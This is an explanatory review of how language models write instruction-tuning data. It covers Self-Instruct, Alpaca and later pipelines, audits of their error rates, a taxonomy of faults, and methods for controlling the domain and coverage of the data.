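# Reliability of instruction data written by language models

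## How language models write their own instruction data

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on pairs of instructions and answers so that it does what people ask. An instruction can be anything a user might type, such as a request to shorten an email or list the countries named in a paragraph. People wrote the early collections of these pairs, but since late 2022 language models have written a growing share of both the instructions and the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now train on data that their own models produced. Since 2023, critics have complained that the makers of these datasets do not specify which subjects and content the instructions cover, and do not check whether the answers are accurate or would satisfy a professional.

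According to *FineInstructions* (Patel and Raffel, 2026), a language model usually first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of unstructured text, then trains on a much smaller set of instructions and responses. This second stage, called instruction tuning, is needed because models respond poorly to instructions without it. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to GPT-3, a large OpenAI model without this tuning, and found that it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have.

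Human-written examples are expensive because, according to Wang and colleagues, writing them takes creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them. Their variety is also limited, because annotators tend to fall back on tasks already popular in language research. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reports prices for a much simpler job, labelling film-review sentences "positive" or "negative". Human-labelled sentences cost between $221 and $300 for 3,000, while the same number from GPT-3 cost $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached only 76% accuracy, against 88% for one trained on 3,000 human-labelled ones.

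### The Self-Instruct pipeline

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write the training examples. Each example has an instruction I, an optional input X and an answer Y, and a model M should satisfy M(I, X) = Y. The model that writes the examples is the generator, and it imitates seed tasks, which are examples written by people. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks without reference to existing datasets.

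GPT-3 first generates only the instructions. The prompt opens with the line "Come up with a series of tasks", lists eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and leaves Task 9 blank. GPT-3 continues the list until it stops by itself, hits the length limit or reaches Task 16. Six of the eight instructions come from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's own earlier output, a mix meant to promote diversity. Instructions that pass filtering join the pool, and later prompts can include them.

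GPT-3 is then asked whether each new instruction describes a classification task, meaning one whose answer must come from a small set of labels. The prompt includes 12 seed instructions that describe such tasks and 19 that do not. The check exists because the two kinds of task need their inputs and answers written in different orders.

For ordinary tasks GPT-3 works input-first. Given an instruction to sort a list, it invents a list and then sorts it, with worked examples from other tasks in the prompt to show the format. On classification tasks this order produced lopsided data: when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every answer would have been the same. The output-first order avoids that. GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. (A mistake takes a different form here, since the label exists before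 the text does. An error means that the invented text fails to match its label.)

Filters then remove part of the output. They keep a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The filters also remove instructions that mention images, pictures or graphs, because a text model usually cannot handle them. Other filters remove duplicate examples, examples that pair the same input with different answers, instructions that are too long or too short, and answers that merely repeat the input. All of these rules concern the form of an example, so a fluent answer of normal length that names the wrong capital city passes them.

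This left 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them for classification. The set had 82,439 input-and-answer pairs, which the paper calls instances, because some instructions had several. The answers were short, averaging 18.9 words. Generating the whole set cost about $600, or less than one cent per instance.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data it had written, which cost another $338. GPT-3 learned to produce the answer from a prompt that joined the instruction and the input, and the prompt's layout varied so that the model would not depend on one format. On 119 test tasks from an existing benchmark, its ROUGE-L score, this time measured against a reference answer and out of 100, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with private user data and human annotation, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 new instructions modelled on everyday uses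 such as email and programming, and graded the models' responses themselves. On these, the self-trained model came within 5% of the same InstructGPT version.

Given how GPT-3 behaved before, some of that gain must come from learning to respond at all and then stop. The results on dataset size fit this reading, since improvement on the 252 instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions. Wang and colleagues knew from checking 200 examples by hand that many of the answers were wrong, but they argued that most of the faulty ones were still in the right format or partly correct and so could teach a model to follow instructions.

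### Who writes for whom

Self-Instruct used GPT-3 as both the generator and the student, the model that is trained on the examples. Any false information GPT-3 had learned could therefore end up in its own training examples.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released by Stanford in March 2023, used one model to write the data and a different one to learn from it. It started from the same 175 seed tasks and simplified the pipeline, but its generator was text-davinci-003, a later and stronger InstructGPT model, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89.

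Although Alpaca nearly tied with its generator, text-davinci-003, in a preference test, Taori and colleagues found that it hallucinated (stated false things fluently) often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. The test used the 252 everyday instructions from Self-Instruct, which cover tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so it was poorly suited to finding factual errors of this kind. Alpaca also picked up habits from text-davinci-003, such as typically giving shorter answers than ChatGPT.

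People now often use the name Self-Instruct both for training a model on data it wrote itself and for training it on data written by a stronger model. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Self-Instruct with showing that small open models can learn from data written entirely by a stronger proprietary one, but that describes Alpaca. The distinction matters for any question about errors, because it determines whether the trained model repeats its own mistakes or picks up another model's.

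Wang and colleagues also kept all of GPT-3's instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 write new answers, then trained GPT-3 on the result. This model did 10% better in human evaluation than the one trained on the original answers. Since the instructions and inputs were identical, the answers must account for the difference, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of their accuracy from that of their style, length or completeness.

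All of these methods are ordinary practice in 2026, and developers usually combine them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes chat data built from prompts in public collections of conversations. The developers sampled several answers to each prompt from another open model, GLM-5, and kept the one that a reward model (a model trained on preferences to score answers) rated highest. GLM-5 also wrote the user's turns to extend the conversations. Datasets have become much larger since Alpaca. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 4.4 million examples for competition mathematics alone to train a smaller NVIDIA model, with answers from DeepSeek and OpenAI models. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text, with instruction-following already included in the pretraining data.

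Developers of closed models disclose less, but the EU's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and adds that specialised models may generate examples for instruction following. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions data from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro models. None of the three gives the share of training data that models wrote. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and found the language on synthetic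 data ambiguous. The practice is clearly widespread, but it is unclear how much of any leading model's instruction data comes from it.

### The complaint

Zhang and Yang (2023), who worked at the Chinese financial technology company Du Xiaoman Financial, wanted models with knowledge of a particular business. In *Self-QA*, they objected that instructions from existing methods "cannot specify domains and content" and that the methods cannot "ensure the accuracy and professionalism of the instruction responses". Later work repeatedly returns to this objection.

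They had three methods in mind. Besides Self-Instruct there was Self-Align, which steers the generator with a list of topics and makes its answers follow written principles, and Self-Chat, which trains a chat model on conversations that a model has held with itself. Their own proposal, Self-QA, has the generator write questions and answers from source documents. Zhang and Yang compared the four like this:

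| Method | What the generator starts from | Domain customization | Correctness guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 176 human-written seeds | No | No |
| Self-Align | 195 human-written seeds | No | No |
| Self-Chat | 111,502 supervised dialogues | No | No |
| Self-QA | Unsupervised knowledge (plain text, or tables turned into text) | Yes | Yes |

(The figure of 176 is a slip. Self-Instruct used 175.)

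The entries are the judgement of Zhang and Yang, who have a competing method and measured no error rate for any of the four methods, including their own. The "No" for Self-Instruct in the domain column is also a little strong. Their introduction calls its control over domains only "limited", which is easier to defend. Wang and colleagues observe that coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely, so whoever picks the seeds has some influence over the subject matter. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) classes Self-Instruct as "seed expansion" and contrasts it with direct prompting, where the maker of the dataset gives the generator a topic and a format. The original pipeline has no step that does this. The objection about correctness holds, because no step of the pipeline compares an answer with anything outside the generator.

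Professionalism appears in the sentence but has no column in the table, and Zhang and Yang never define it. It is different from correctness. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to answer patients' questions about medicines, and someone offers it a generated dataset. The hospital needs to know whether the dataset covers medicines, and which ones. If the dataset's makers did not specify this and cannot control it, the dataset is domain-vague. The hospital also needs factual accuracy, meaning that the claims in the answers are true. An answer that gives 4 grams a day as the usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is accurate.

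A pharmacist might still not let that answer reach a patient, because it doesn't mention that the same dose can harm someone with liver disease or a very low body weight. The answer lacks professional quality, meaning that a qualified practitioner would not accept it as safe, complete and suited to the case. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. A dataset containing only questions about medicines can be full of wrong doses, and even if every dose is right, it can still leave out a warning that a particular patient needed.

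## What counts as a faulty example, and how common faults are

Wang and colleagues checked the instruction, input and answer separately in each example GPT-3 produced. They counted an instruction as valid if it described a task that made sense, an input as valid if it suited the instruction, and an answer as valid if it was a correct and acceptable response to the instruction and input together. An example was fully valid only if all three fields were valid.

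One of GPT-3's instructions is "The house on fire! go!", which doesn't describe a task, and its answer (fetch a pan of water from the kitchen) is also faulty. Another asks for a story built from a list of words, but the input contains no list. The annotator marked the input as faulty but accepted the story. "What is your salary?" was accepted as an instruction and needs no input, but GPT-3 answered it with a few lines of code, so only the answer was faulty.

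The annotator judged some examples generously. When an instruction asked for a random password, GPT-3 wrote a Python function to generate one, and the annotator accepted it. The annotator also accepted an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that probably wouldn't work for a beginner, since it ends with wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end.

### Six kinds of fault

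Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) needed examples with known errors to test automatic error detectors. In *DONKII*, they inspected three instruction datasets, including Alpaca, and grouped the errors they found into six categories.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | The answer is missing, ungrammatical, in the wrong form or off the instruction | An empty answer to a request for a flow chart of how a web browser works |
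| Factual knowledge and mathematics | The answer contains a false claim, a miscalculation or a fact that changes over time | 12.67 as the average of 10, 12 and 15 (it is 12.33) |
| Noise | One of the fields contains stray text | An input field with the words "No input required." |
| Underspecified input | The instruction and input lack information that the task needs | A request for a tweet about an article, where the input is only the words "The article" |
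| Model-modality mismatch | The task needs an image, a table or web access, which a text-only model lacks | A question about how to use "this photo" in marketing, with no photo |
| Formatting | Spaces are missing, or punctuation stands in for them | "togotothe tidepool" |

The first five examples come from Alpaca. The last comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, which researchers compiled from existing datasets, so data made by people has faults too. The annotators agreed that 17 of its 1,613 tasks had contained widespread errors before a final round of peer review.

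These categories are stricter in places than the check by Wang and colleagues, which accepted a Python function as a password. That answer would probably fail here, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues say a program that calculates an average doesn't follow the instruction when the user asked for the average itself.

An otherwise good example can contain a factual fault. One Alpaca instruction asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer in the dataset adds the numbers to get 34, then divides by 5 to get 6.4. The sum and method are right, but 34 divided by 5 is 6.8. Anyone who checked only whether the answer was clear and on topic would accept it.

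Another instruction asks for ten fruits to be sorted into three categories and doesn't name the categories. The answer puts peaches, grapes and watermelons into "Category 2". Nobody can judge whether this grouping is right, because the instruction gives no criterion for sorting. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such examples as errors because they think a model should ask for missing information rather than make it up. In the tweet example, the generator made it up. Its answer says that rescuers in Thailand have freed 63 bears, although there was no article to take that number from.

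Alpaca also contains a request to summarise a New York Times article about the rise of AI, with only a web address as the input. The generator could not open the page but wrote a summary anyway. Weber-Genzel and colleagues class this as a modality mismatch because they assume the student is a text-only model without tools. That assumption no longer holds for many chat models, which can search the web and read images. But the example would still be faulty for a student that can browse, because it demonstrates summarising a page without opening it.

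Some answers become wrong over time. One in Alpaca puts the average salary of a customer service developer at "usually around $74,508", without giving a year or country. Even if that figure was correct when text-davinci-003 wrote it, it will not stay correct. The annotation guidelines in *DONKII* favor questions whose answers do not change, so asking for the 46th president of the United States is better than asking for the current one.

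The categories overlap more than the table suggests. One Alpaca input reads "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'", with no data attached, and the answer gives a mean income of $50,000. Weber-Genzel and colleagues list this as a modality mismatch because the task needs a table, but the input is also underspecified and the figure is invented. They do not claim that their list is complete, and they deliberately left out toxicity, safety and hallucination as topics that need separate work, although the 63 bears are a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The list also has no category for professional quality, so an answer that gave an accurate paracetamol dose but omitted the warning about liver disease would not count as faulty under any of the six categories.

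An underspecified instruction is also a different fault from a domain-vague dataset. Adding three category names repairs the fruit example, but even if someone repaired every such instruction in Alpaca, a hospital still would not know how many of the 52,000 examples concern medicines. Conversely, a dataset made up entirely of fruit-sorting tasks has a clear domain, even if every instruction leaves out the categories. The *DONKII* guidelines tell annotators to ignore differences that matter only to the dataset as a whole, such as whether an example adds variety. Checking examples one at a time therefore cannot reveal that a dataset is domain-vague.

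The error counts in *DONKII* also cannot show how common faults are in Alpaca. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 examples that volunteers had already changed or removed while cleaning Alpaca by hand and with automatic rules. They paired each with a similar example from the cleaned version. Three of the researchers then discussed each pair and decided whether one example was clearly better.

This gave them 146 faulty examples. Noise accounted for 77, modality mismatches for 29, factual or mathematical errors for 14, and incorrect outputs and underspecified inputs for 13 each. Factual errors may be more common than these counts suggest. The volunteers' cleaning probably favoured the faults that are easiest to spot, since a simple rule can find every "No input required", but someone has to look up a salary to know it is wrong. The researchers also told annotators to treat a pair as equal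 when in doubt. Even experts found the work hard, and they sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds during the discussion.

### Four audits

To estimate how common faults are, Wang and colleagues drew 200 of GPT-3's instructions at random and picked one input-and-answer pair for each. One of the paper's authors judged 92% of the instructions, 79% of the inputs and 58% of the answers to be valid. All three were judged valid in 54% of the examples.

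In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used a different generator, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. They showed it three examples at a time and had it write a fourth, using only 15 human-written examples in total. They sampled the instructions and inputs partly at random for variety, but always took the most probable next word in the answers to favour correctness. Their filters removed only incomplete examples, duplicates and copies of the prompt.

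The researchers then analysed 200 random examples from the resulting 68,478 and found 113 correct, or 56.5%. Of the 87 faulty examples, 9 had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that did not match the task and 43 had wrong answers. Each was counted under only one fault. The audit covered only the original examples, but the full dataset has 240,670 because a model also rephrased the instructions. The rephrased versions kept the original inputs and answers, so a wrong answer in the original set usually appears several times in the full one.

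At least one mark in this audit is open to dispute. An instruction asks whether it is true or false that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole. The generator answered "False", and Honovich and colleagues marked that as incorrect.

A more recent audit, *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025), tested whether small open models could do the same job as GPT-3. It used the 175 Self-Instruct seeds with three generators, Mistral 7B and two sizes of LLaMA 2. Before each model wrote its inputs and answers, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. The score combined a reward model's rating with automatic measures of how natural, coherent and understandable the text was, but no part of it directly measured whether an answer was true.

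Each generator produced 15,000 instructions. Experts, including one of the paper's authors, checked 100 from each and found between 58% and 65% of the answers valid. Roy and colleagues write that "all the instructions remain valid", but their own table lists 5% to 10% of them as invalid. They did not audit data from the same models without the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from these figures whether that step improved the answers.

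In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) built a Tajik-language chatbot for schools in Tajikistan and trained it on 40,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Gemini generated the examples from passages of Tajik textbooks, Wikipedia articles and other reference material. Native speakers reviewed a random sample of several hundred examples, with each subject represented in proportion. They checked whether the facts were correct, whether the Tajik was natural, whether the tone suited a teacher, and whether the answer contained hallucinations or traces of the source material's language.

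Liashkov and colleagues report "a low defect rate" but give no figure. In a set of 40,000 examples, a 1% rate would mean about 400 faulty examples and a 5% rate about 2,000, and readers cannot tell which is closer. The reviewers corrected or removed the faulty examples they found, but they had looked at only a few percent of the data at most, so any faults in the rest stayed in.

| Audit | Generator | Examples checked | Valid instructions | Valid inputs | Valid answers | Valid throughout |
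|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 | 200 | 92% | 79% | 58% | 54% |
| Honovich and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | 200 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | 56.5% |
| Roy and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | 100 | 90% | 81% | 58% | Not reported |
| Roy and colleagues | LLaMA 2 13B | 100 | 94% | 83% | 65% | Not reported |
| Roy and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 100 | 95% | 76% | 64% | Not reported |
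| Liashkov and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Several hundred | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### How to read the figures

A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. If p is the share of valid examples in a random sample of n, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 54% of 200, this is about 47% to 61%. The interval for *Unnatural Instructions* is about 50% to 63%, so the two datasets may well have the same share of valid examples. With only 100 examples per generator, the margins in *REFINE-AF* are close to 10 points either way, so the gap between 58% and 65% could easily be due to chance.

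The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes or leniency by the annotator. The Self-Instruct audit had only one annotator, who was also an author of the method. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figure for this audit, but they do for a related task in which two people graded models' responses from A to D. Agreement on that task was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.75 when they merged the four grades into acceptable and unacceptable. A second annotator could plausibly have moved the 54% by several points.

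Faults in the three fields tend to occur in the same examples. If they were independent, the share of examples valid in all three fields would be 0.92 × 0.79 × 0.58, or about 42%. The actual share was 54%, and 42% lies outside the interval around it. This clustering is to be expected, since GPT-3 can hardly give a good answer to an instruction that makes no sense. Of the 92 examples with any fault, 84 had a bad answer.

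The generator also gave bad answers when the instruction and input were valid. Of the 200 examples in the Self-Instruct sample, 16 had invalid instructions and 42 had invalid inputs. Depending on how far these overlap, between 142 and 158 examples had both a valid instruction and a valid input, and 108 of those also had a valid answer. The generator therefore failed on 24% to 32% of the examples with a valid instruction and input.

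A similar calculation works for *Unnatural Instructions* if Honovich and colleagues listed each faulty example under the earliest field that failed. Excluding the 9 bad instructions and 35 bad inputs leaves 156 sound tasks, of which the generator got 43 wrong, or 28%. In both datasets, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers to sound tasks were wrong or unacceptable. This range is more useful than the 54% figure for assessing the complaint about accuracy, because the 54% figure does not separate wrong answers from muddled questions.

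The audits do not show steady progress, even though the reported figures rise from 54% and 56.5% in 2022 to as much as 65% in 2025, followed by a "low defect rate" in 2026. The *REFINE-AF* percentages are for answers alone, and the matching figure for Self-Instruct is 58%, the same as LLaMA 2 7B's score. At most 58% of that model's examples can be valid throughout, because an example with an invalid answer is not valid throughout.

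The generators differ in training, size and input as well as age. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, unlike text-davinci-002. The models in *REFINE-AF* were much smaller but had extra training in generating instruction data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had source passages to work from. The studies also differ in the kinds of task they cover and how strict their annotators were.

An audit done after filtering measures the generator and the filter together. A generator that gets half its answers wrong can still produce a clean dataset if a good filter removes the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues checked what was left after removing near-duplicates and malformed examples, while Honovich and colleagues filtered very little. Neither set of filters looked for false statements, so filtering may make little difference here, but it could make a large difference for a dataset whose makers compare answers with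 known solutions.

A fair comparison would give several generators the same instructions and have the same annotators mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also need much larger samples, about 1,500 examples from each dataset, to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 54% from one of 59%. The two audits from 2022 are also a poor guide to what current models write. Today's generators are far more capable, but developers give them much harder tasks than the short ones in Self-Instruct.

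### Whether partly wrong examples are worth keeping

The researchers who ran the two audits from 2022 were not very worried by the results. Like Wang and colleagues, Honovich and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful for training. In their illustration, the task is to read a list of countries and their capitals, along with some clues, and name the country each clue refers to. The input has no list, only a clue about a capital city on two continents, and the generator answered "Istanbul, Turkey".

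Honovich and colleagues marked the example as incorrect because the list was missing. They argue that it is still informative, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia and so fits the clue. But the clue is about a capital, and the capital of Turkey is Ankara. The instruction also asked only for a country. The example supports their point by showing a model how to answer a clue with a place. But it also wrongly implies that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, and they do not mention this in their defence.

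How much a faulty example can teach seems to depend on the fault. The Alpaca example with the wrong mean still shows the right method, and a student might learn the method without the error. An answer that consists of a single wrong fact can teach only its form. Alpaca also contains an example of this kind, a sentence about the average air pressure in human lungs that the *DONKII* annotators classed as a factual error. A yes-or-no audit counts each of the two as one faulty example.

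Researchers also disagree about which habits are good. Honovich and colleagues give the Istanbul example credit because the generator coped without the list. Under the standard of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the same behaviour is a fault because a model should ask for information it needs but lacks. The example would suit a model meant to always attempt an answer, but probably not a tool for a pharmacy.

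Honovich and colleagues argue that the noise is tolerable because a model trained on their data had benchmark scores competitive with those of a model trained on human-made data. But their model learned from the correct and faulty examples together, so its scores show only that the dataset is useful as a whole. The scores would look the same if all the benefit had come from the correct examples.

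## Why self-written instructions leave the domain open, and how to specify it

The original Self-Instruct pipeline did not let users specify a subject, so a hospital could not use it to request training examples about medicines. The subject of each new instruction depended on the eight examples in the prompt and on GPT-3's tendencies.

A little probability shows where the gap is. Let x be an instruction and d a domain, such as medicines or cookery. The chance that the pipeline produces x is

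P(x) = Σ P(d) × P(x | d)

with the sum running over all domains. P(d) is the share of the dataset that falls in domain d, and P(x | d) is the chance of that particular instruction among all those in the domain. The hospital cares most about P(d), which in Self-Instruct is the result of another sum:

P(d) = Σ P(c) × P(d | c)

Here c is a set of eight example instructions, and the sum runs over every set that a prompt might contain. Wang and colleagues had some influence over P(c) because they wrote the seed instructions. P(d | c) is the probability that GPT-3 generates an instruction in domain d when prompted with those examples. This probability comes from GPT-3's training, and nobody controls it.

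Even the seeds give little control over the domain. Each prompt includes six of the 175, so a single seed about medicines would appear in about 3.4% of prompts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* that a generator tends to write instructions similar to the examples in its prompt, so the other prompts would mostly produce instructions on other subjects. The two instructions taken from GPT-3's earlier output can also reinforce whatever subjects were common at the start.

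If a hypothetical 0.1% of the 52,445 instructions concern medicines, the hospital gets about 52 of them. To collect 10,000 at the same rate, it would have to generate 10 million instructions. That would cost about $114,000 at Self-Instruct's prices, and the hospital would discard nearly all of the examples.

### The novelty rule

The pipeline keeps instructions varied mainly by limiting the ROUGE-L similarity between them to 0.7, but this limit can also exclude instructions that a specialised dataset needs. For example, "Explain the side effects of aspirin" and the same sentence with "ibuprofen" each have six words and share five in the same order, so their score is 5/6, or 0.83. If the first instruction is already in the pool, the pipeline rejects the second. A medical dataset needs both, because doctors give ibuprofen to children but generally avoid giving them aspirin.

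In general, changing one word in an instruction of n words gives a score of (n − 1)/n, which is above 0.7 whenever n is at least 4. In an instruction of 16 words, about the average for Self-Instruct, changing four words still gives a score of 0.75. But "What harm can aspirin do?" scores only 0.18 against the first sentence and passes, although it means almost the same thing.

The rule compares instructions and ignores inputs, so a pipeline could get around it by reusing one instruction with many inputs. For example, the instruction could be "Explain the side effects of this drug", with a different drug in each input. But GPT-3 wrote only about 1.6 input-and-answer pairs per instruction, so the original pipeline made little use of this.

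It is less clear how much harm the rule does in practice. *Explore-Instruct* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) kept the 0.7 limit in a method for particular domains, and compared students trained with and without it. On 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 6.8% with the rule and 6.6% without, a difference of one problem. For rewriting text, its win rate against a rival model was 75.6% with the rule and 69.8% without, but the first figure rests on only 45 comparisons that had a winner. The rule seems to have helped slightly, if at all. None of the domains tested depends on asking the same question about hundreds of drugs, where the rule should do the most harm.

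### How alike models' answers to open prompts are

"Come up with a series of tasks" is an open prompt: it has many acceptable answers. Recent research on open prompts gives some idea of how a generator behaves when the prompt doesn't name a subject. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries from real users, 50 times per query. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

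Answers from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers, which began "Empower Your Journey".

These numbers overstate the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still a real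 effect. Neither team measured how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be.

The answers themselves are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The models gave many other metaphors, but most were rare. A sculptor appeared in 18.4% of the answers, a candle in 2.3% and a book in 0.9% (some answers gave several metaphors).

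Neither study had models write training instructions, so applying their findings to datasets is an inference. But if a model chooses subjects the way it chooses metaphors, a few subjects will fill much of the dataset and many others, possibly including medicines, will each appear only a few times. Switching to another company's model might not help much, because different models favour similar choices.

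Asking for originality helps only partly, so a maker who needs questions about medicines is better off asking for them directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on twelve topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

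### Diversity, coverage and depth

Diversity and coverage are different properties, though papers on synthetic data often use "diverse" and "broad" interchangeably. A dataset is diverse if its examples differ from one another. Its coverage is how much it includes of a list of what it should contain. A dataset of identically worded questions about the side effects of 2,000 drugs covers those drugs well but is not very diverse. Self-Instruct's data is diverse but may not contain a single question about warfarin. Nobody can calculate coverage without a list, so nobody can report it for a dataset whose domain is vague.

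Depth has two meanings. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) uses it for the complexity of the instructions, and uses "coverage" for types of task and categories of knowledge. A dose calculation for a patient with failing kidneys and three other prescriptions adds depth in this sense. Wan and colleagues use "depth" for how finely a dataset divides a task into subtasks. Splitting "side effects" into side effects in pregnancy, in children and in old age adds this kind of depth, even if every question is easy.

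The usual measure of diversity counts pairs of a main verb and its object, such as "write essay". Wang and colleagues found this structure in only 26,559 of their 52,445 instructions, so the measure leaves out about half the dataset. It also doesn't distinguish between questions about different drugs, which matters to the hospital. "Explain the side effects of aspirin" is counted as "explain effects", so the same question about a thousand drugs would count as one pair.

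Topic labels come closer to measuring coverage. A person or a model assigns each example to a category, and the maker counts the categories. The result depends on the list of categories used. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 26,070 user queries into 17 categories, the model proposed another 314 that were not on their list. A label can also hide a lack of variety, since 52 examples labelled "medicines" might all be about aspirin.

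A third measure is the share of examples that a judge considers appropriate to the domain. This detects stray examples but not gaps in coverage, so a medical dataset of 10,000 questions about aspirin would score 100%.

### Taxonomies, trees and personas

Zhang and Yang set P(d) through source documents, but several other methods need no documents. In these methods, the generator still determines P(x | d) even if the maker fixes the domain, so a request for questions about medicines may produce mostly questions about the best-known ones. The maker therefore divides the domain into smaller parts and requests examples for each.

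Li and colleagues did this for all of human knowledge with a method called GLAN. GPT-4 listed fields of knowledge and human annotators voted on which to keep, which left 126 disciplines. For each discipline, GPT-4 listed subjects, usually 100 to 200, and then wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session. To produce an example, the pipeline randomly picked one or two sessions and up to five concepts, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote a homework question about them. GPT-3.5 then answered it.

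Randomly combining concepts produces many selections from a short list. A session with five concepts allows 31 selections, and two such sessions allow another 575 selections of two to five concepts that include at least one from each session. Li and colleagues generated 10 million examples, or about 79,000 per discipline on average. Anyone who needs another field can add it to the taxonomy and generate examples for that field alone.

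The taxonomy now influences the proportion of each subject, so someone has to check the proportions too. Li and colleagues built a test set with 50 questions for each discipline. Applied sciences make up 42.1% of it and formal sciences, such as mathematics, only 3.2%, because the taxonomy has far more applied disciplines than formal ones.

Despite the wider coverage of the GLAN data, training on it improved Mistral 7B's scores only in science, technology and mathematics. Li and colleagues tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its score in those fields rose from 52.0% to 60.1%, but its humanities score fell from 56.5% to 54.9%, and its scores in the social sciences and in a group that includes business and health each fell by 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to work step by step, which helps with calculation but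 can introduce errors when a question mainly tests memory.

Explore-Instruct starts from one domain, meaning a kind of use such as rewriting text or solving mathematics problems. The generator, GPT-3.5, splits the domain into subtasks and then splits those again. Its prompt includes the existing tree of tasks so that it proposes something new, and it also returns to parent tasks to look for subtasks it missed. Wan and colleagues allowed eight subtasks at the first level and six under each of those, so the tree could have up to 48 tasks at the bottom. GPT-3.5 then wrote up to 500 instructions and answers for each task.

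They compared this with a domain-aware version of Self-Instruct, which starts from seeds in the chosen domain. With 10,000 examples from each method, the tree doubled the number of different verb-noun pairs in mathematics, from 451 to 917, but barely changed it in brainstorming, from 781 to 790. The student's score on the mathematics problems rose from 4.0% to 6.8%, still far below ChatGPT's 34.8%. Even a small gain is worth having, because exploring the tree added less than 1% to the cost.

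Personas vary the imagined person asking the question. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), the generator receives a short description of someone and writes what that person might ask or need. A description of a pharmacist will probably lead to questions about medicines, but the dataset's maker controls the subject only indirectly.

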